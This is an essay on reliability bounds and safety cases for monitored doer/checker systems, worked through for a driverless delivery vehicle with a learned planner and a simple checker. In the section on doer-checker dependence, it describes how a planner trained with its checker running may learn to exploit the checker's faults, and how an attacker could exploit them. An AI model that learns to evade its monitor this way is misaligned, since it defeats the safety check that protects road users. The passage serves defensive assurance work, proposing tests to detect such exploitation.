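An assessor is more likely to have a confidence level than an exact value. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that $P_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $P_B$ is below $10^{-4}$. Littlewood and Povyakalo proved that the assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The claims multiply to $10^{-8}$ and the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

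The rule works because the product can exceed $10^{-8}$ only if at least one of the two claims is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% plus 10%, however the two doubts are related. The assessor therefore doesn't need a separate $C$, but must allow for possible shared faults when estimating the two doubts.

The rule gives no information about the other 15%, where the system could be very bad. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect for an assessor who is 95% confident that $P_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95% confident that the checker's figure is below $10^{-2}$. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the average failure probability is about 0.05, because there could be a 5% chance that the doer always fails and the checker is faulty. If the assessor is also certain that the two figures are no higher than $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ respectively, the worst-case average falls to about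 $5 \times 10^{-6}$. A certifier should therefore ask for the worst credible value of each figure as well as the value the team is confident in.

### Checkers that are nearly perfect

Perfection is also hard to test for. A checker that passes a million tests without a failure might be perfect, or it might fail once in ten million demands. Zhao and colleagues report that, if an assessor has only limited prior beliefs, even an infinite number of successful tests might not increase confidence in perfection.

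Their solution is to make the slightly weaker claim that a checker is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its probability of failure on a demand is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, chosen so that it would probably never fail in the lifetime of the fleet. For example, 100 delivery vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year for ten years accumulate two million hours. At one real hazard per 10,000 hours, they encounter 200 hazards, and for a 99% chance of catching them all, $\varepsilon$ has to be about $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

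If $p_B$ is now the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original product. The advantage is that successful tests now count as evidence. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, with $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-6}$, the upper limit on $p_B$ starts at 10%. It falls to 4.7% after 1,000 demands without a failure, to 2.5% after 100,000, and to about one in a million after ten million demands.

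They describe the improvement as modest for realistic numbers of tests. But a short checker program can run millions of simulated demands, so the method may suit checkers better than reactors. The simulated demands would still have to resemble real ones, and they would test only the software.

### A checker that works all the time

A reactor's protection system waits for a demand, but the delivery vehicle's planner is driving all the time and could do something dangerous at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use rates for monitored systems:

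$$\text{missed-hazard rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

$F_A$ is the rate at which the doer acts dangerously, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the checker has a fault that could make it miss a hazard. $M_1$ is the rate of missed hazards caused by anything the doer and the checker share, such as a sensor.

Suppose $M_1$ is $10^{-7}$ per hour, $F_A$ is $10^{-4}$ per hour and $P_{B1}$ is $10^{-3}$. The product of $F_A$ and $P_{B1}$ is $10^{-7}$ per hour, and adding $M_1$ gives a total of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Over the fleet's two million hours, the planners would act dangerously about 200 times, and the expected number of missed hazards would be at most 0.4.

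| Improvement | $M_1$ | $F_A$ | $P_{B1}$ | Missed hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Checker 100 times better | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Planner 100 times better | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Shared failures 10 times rarer | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
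| Shared failures 10 times rarer, checker 10 times better | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |

When the checker's own failures and the failures it shares with the doer contribute about equally to the risk, making the checker a hundred times better only halves the risk, because the shared failures remain. Making both the checker and the shared parts ten times better reduces the risk tenfold. Money spent on a second sensor or a separate power supply is then worth at least as much as money spent on another proof about the checker.

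Littlewood and Rushby think good design can make $M_1$ small, but a small $M_1$ is hard to confirm by driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour takes 30 million hours without a failure, which would take this fleet 150 years. Confirming the planner's rate of $10^{-4}$ takes only 30,000 hours, or about eight weeks. The estimate of $M_1$ therefore has to come from failure data for each shared part and an analysis of what each failure would do. The shared parts include the brakes, which both the planner and the fallback use.

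The formula also assumes that the checker tests the right conditions. If 1% of the planner's dangerous actions involve hazards the checker doesn't cover, they add $10^{-6}$ per hour, five times as much as everything else combined. It seems best to write this as a separate term, $U$, so that nobody overlooks it:

$$\text{missed-hazard rate} \le U + M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

An airliner must meet a much stricter target, usually $10^{-9}$ per hour for each potentially catastrophic failure. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about $10^7$ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, there are 100 such failures to prevent, and each can have a rate of only about $10^{-9}$ per hour.

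### The cost of false trips

A checker also creates a risk of its own. With $c_1$ as the cost of a missed hazard and $c_2$ as the cost of a false trip, Littlewood and Rushby give the total risk per hour as at most

$$c_1\,(M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2})$$

$M_2$ is the rate of false trips caused by shared parts. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the checker has a fault that could cause false trips, and $F_{B2}$ is how often it would trip falsely if it had such a fault.

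The second bracket can be more demanding because the checker can trip falsely without any dangerous action by the doer. If false trips have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. But if tests show that even a faulty checker would rarely trip falsely, with $F_{B2}$ around $10^{-3}$, a $P_{B2}$ of $10^{-3}$ may be enough.

Most of the delivery vehicle's false trips come from wide margins and stray reflections, not from faults in the checker, so the operator should put the measured rate of all false trips, one per 100 hours, into the second bracket. If one false trip in 100,000 does as much harm as a missed hazard, false trips add the equivalent of $10^{-7}$ missed hazards per hour. The total risk, leaving out uncovered hazards, is then $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, compared with about $10^{-4}$ for a vehicle with no checker. If one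 false trip in 1,000 did that much harm, the checker would still be worth having, but false trips would cause 98% of the remaining risk.

### When the doer can find the checker's faults

All these products depend on the assumption that learning the checker is faulty gives no information about when the doer will fail. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two urns. One contains every situation the system might meet, and the other contains every checker the team might have produced. Drawing a faulty checker from the second urn does not affect which situation is drawn from the first.

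This is reasonable if the team develops the planner without reference to the checker. If the planner's behaviour can depend on the checker's faults, only a weaker formula is safe:

$$\text{missed-hazard rate} \le U + M_1 + F_{A \mid \text{faulty}} \times P_{B1}$$

The rate at which the doer acts dangerously when the checker is faulty, $F_{A \mid \text{faulty}}$, can be far higher than $F_A$.

The dependence can arise unintentionally, for example when designers give the planner the checker's limits to reduce false trips. If the checker's braking rate is wrongly set to 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² and the planner uses the same figure, the planner will also leave too little room to stop. Designers can prevent this by giving the planner more cautious limits from a separately approved source.

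Training can create a stronger dependence, because a planner that trains with the checker running may learn to exploit the checker's faults. If the planner then acts dangerously once in ten hours while the checker is faulty, $F_{A \mid \text{faulty}}$ is 0.1 and the product is $10^{-4}$ per hour, the same as for the original planner with no checker.

Tests would reveal this only if something other than the checker judged which actions were dangerous. Developers could also plant a fault in a copy of the checker, train a copy of the planner against it, and see whether the planner learns to exploit the fault. If it does, they should assume the planner would exploit real faults too. A safer approach is to train the planner without the checker and then measure $F_A$ on the finished planner.

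An attacker who controls the planner can act dangerously at any time, so $F_A$ is no longer meaningful. The team can still make a claim about the checker. If $P_{B1}$ is $10^{-3}$, there is a 99.9% chance that the checker has no fault for the attacker to exploit, however long the attack lasts. This is a single probability for the whole fleet, not a rate per hour, because every vehicle runs the same checker. The other 0.1% is the chance that an attacker could defeat all 100 vehicles.

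The claim covers neither hazards that the checker never tests for nor attacks on shared parts. Someone who can dazzle the lidar can make it fail deliberately, so the $10^{-7}$ for $M_1$ no longer applies either.

A quasi-perfect checker that fails in one random situation in a million is excellent in ordinary traffic, but it offers no protection against an attacker, who can create that situation on purpose. Ten million successful random tests are also weak evidence of safety against an attacker. A proof is much stronger evidence because it covers every input, however rare. A safety case for a learned or networked planner should therefore claim both a failure rate for ordinary faults and a probability of perfection for deliberate ones.

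### What the standards allow

Standards rarely require these probabilities directly. They mostly set assurance levels for the parts and rules for how much a checker can lower the level the doer needs.

ARP4754 is the main guideline for developing aircraft systems. Littlewood and Rushby report that it lets designers build a Level A system from a Level C operating channel and a Level A monitor. The doer can therefore be two levels below the checker, but it still needs substantial evidence. The table with this pairing was under revision when they wrote. SAE has since published ARP4754A and, in 2023, ARP4754B, so a project should confirm the permitted combinations in the edition its certifier accepts.

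ASTM F3269 places its requirements on the checker instead. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues described, the checker inherits the level that the doer's function would have needed. ASTM lists the published second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), as active. According to its scope, a safety assessment determines the level. The result will often be the same, because the assessment should give the checker the strictest level if it is the only protection against a catastrophic failure.

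F3269 allows a doer with no conventional assurance evidence, such as an automotive part whose source code is unavailable. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers don't have to treat the doer as a complete black box and can take partial credit for any assurance work already done on it. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, so a team that follows it has to deal with a shared processor or clock separately.

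For road vehicles, ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. A further category, QM ("quality management"), is below A and requires only ordinary quality control. The standard allows a requirement to be divided between two elements, which it calls decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted divisions. A level D requirement can become C plus A, or B plus B. A requirement at any level can also stay at that level on one element, with QM on the other. This last option fits a doer/checker design, with a QM planner and a level D checker.

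*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a requirement can be divided between two elements only if each can satisfy it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. The delivery vehicle's checker can stop for a parked van without the planner's help, so the requirement to stop can be divided. The checker can't make way for an ambulance, so the planner has to meet any requirement to do so at its full level. If the planner and the checker share a lidar, one fault defeats both, and the team can't claim independence unless the lidar meets the full level or a different kind of sensor backs it up.

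The same paper points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching a function off makes the vehicle safe. This isn't true of a moving driverless vehicle, so its fallback has to keep working after a fault.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) considers decomposition for learned components and cites earlier work that checks the independence of redundant subsystems while the vehicle runs. Such checks could help when parts change after sale. But learned components can fail together, so using different suppliers or architectures is not enough evidence of independence.

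| Standard | The doer | The checker | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754 | Level C, for a Level A system | Level A | ARP4754B (2023) |
| ASTM F3269 | May be unassured | Level set by the safety assessment | F3269-21 |
| ISO 26262 | May be QM | Full level, and independent of the doer | 2018 |

ISO is revising its *Road vehicles* standard. A 12-week vote on the draft of the next edition of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools, began on 14 October 2026. Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, was at an earlier stage, and ISO closed comments on a working draft in March 2026. The 2018 edition applies until the new parts appear.

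A team can comply with F3269 or ISO 26262 and still leave a high remaining risk, because both allow a doer that the team knows almost nothing about. If the planner acted dangerously once an hour instead of once in 10,000 hours, $F_A \times P_{B1}$ would rise from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ per hour. A certifier should ask for evidence about the planner even if the standard doesn't require it.

### New rules for AI in vehicles and aircraft

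On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and have a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks. Auditors must examine this system, and simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

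GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185. The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle, so it could apply to an on-road delivery vehicle, depending on how the authorities classify the vehicle. A parallel set of global technical rules requires virtual, track and road tests, plus monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

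These requirements concern the evidence and the organisation behind it more than the design. A manufacturer can make a checker central to the safety case, but has to argue for its value. The monitoring requirement suits a doer/checker system well, because the system already records what the planner tried to do each time the checker trips.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to support the EU's AI Act. Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal's publication to 10 November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the assurance requirements to the effect on safety. It covers safety risk mitigation, as does a chapter of EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning. A checker is an obvious candidate for such a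 mitigation. A second proposal will connect the general rules to existing aviation regulations, so applicants can't yet determine from the first one what assurance level a monitor needs on a particular aircraft.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is also writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's August presentation, gives June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE lists a supplementary study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a draft due in mid-2027. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding results, so it is the method most likely to teach a doer to exploit its checker. Until that study appears, teams that use reinforcement learning will have to make their own argument about independence.

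### A safety case for the delivery vehicle

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems with learned components. For a monitored system, they divide the argument into three claims: the learned component has the properties it needs, the guards detect departures from safe operation, and the recovery actions work. A further claim has to justify why these three together make the system safe. Most of their reasoning supports this further claim, because it has to address shared inputs and guards that intervene too often.

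They also recommend recording "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. Their examples for monitors include too little diversity between sensor and guard, guards that intervene too readily and make the wider system unsafe, an undefined threat model, and a monitor that becomes outdated as the learned component changes. Recording these gives the certifier specific objections to examine, and the team must answer each one or admit that it remains open.

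Suppose the delivery company and its certifier agree on a target of fewer than $10^{-6}$ serious events per hour. The estimates so far are $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for missed hazards, $10^{-7}$ for harm from false trips and $10^{-6}$ for uncovered hazards. The total is $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, so the vehicle misses the target. Making the checker better at the hazards it covers would not be enough, because the uncovered hazards alone reach the limit. The company instead removes the routes with the most oncoming traffic and has remote operators deal with emergency vehicles. If this reduces the uncovered share from 1% to 0.3% of the planner's dangerous actions, the total falls to $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

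The top claim is then: "On the approved routes, above freezing and at no more than 12 m/s, the vehicle causes fewer than $10^{-6}$ serious events per hour." Nine claims support it.

| Claim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard list is complete and the checker's conditions are right | Hazard analysis, incident reports, outside review | A hazard that nobody listed |
| 2. Uncovered dangerous actions occur at most $3 \times 10^{-7}$ times an hour | Route limits, targeted planner tests | Drivers use an approved street as a diversion |
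| 3. The planner acts dangerously at most $10^{-4}$ times an hour | 30,000 hours on approved routes without a dangerous action | A planner update changes its behaviour |
| 4. The chance of a relevant fault in the checker, fallback or switch is at most $10^{-3}$ | Proofs, exhaustive tests, hostile-planner tests | The specification is wrong |
| 5. The planner can't get around the checker or disable it | The bypass audit | A technician adds a diagnostic connection |
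| 6. Shared failures cause at most $10^{-7}$ missed hazards an hour | A second type of sensor, separate power, failure data | Heavy rain affects both sensors |
| 7. The brakes act within 0.3 s and achieve 4 m/s² | Worst-case braking tests, a check before each trip | Worn tyres on a wet hill |
| 8. Harm from false trips is equivalent to at most $10^{-7}$ serious events an hour | Trip logs, collision data | Drivers follow more closely than in the data |
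| 9. The other claims stay true after changes | Version control, repeated tests, fleet monitoring | A supplier changes a part without notice |

Claims 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 supply the numbers, and the other four give reasons to believe the numbers describe the real vehicle. Attacks need a separate argument based on claims 4 and 5, since the hourly rates don't apply to them.

Adding the doubts shows how strong each claim has to be. If the team is 95% confident in each of the nine claims, the doubts add up to 45%, which guarantees only 55% confidence in the top claim. To guarantee 90%, the team needs almost 99% confidence in each. The rule is pessimistic because it counts the same doubt more than once when one error can undermine several claims. Still, it gives the team good reason to keep the case short and to spend the most effort on the weakest claim, which for this vehicle is probably the first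 or the sixth.

The case should also state in advance what would overturn it. A fault in the released checker disproves perfection, even if nobody was near the vehicle at the time. A stop that takes more room than the formula allows disproves claim 7. If developers retrain the planner with the checker running, they can't multiply $F_A$ by $P_{B1}$ until they have new evidence of independence. If the estimate of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ is right, the chance of a serious event in the fleet's first 10,000 hours is 0.6%, so one that early would be reason enough to stop the fleet and reopen the case.
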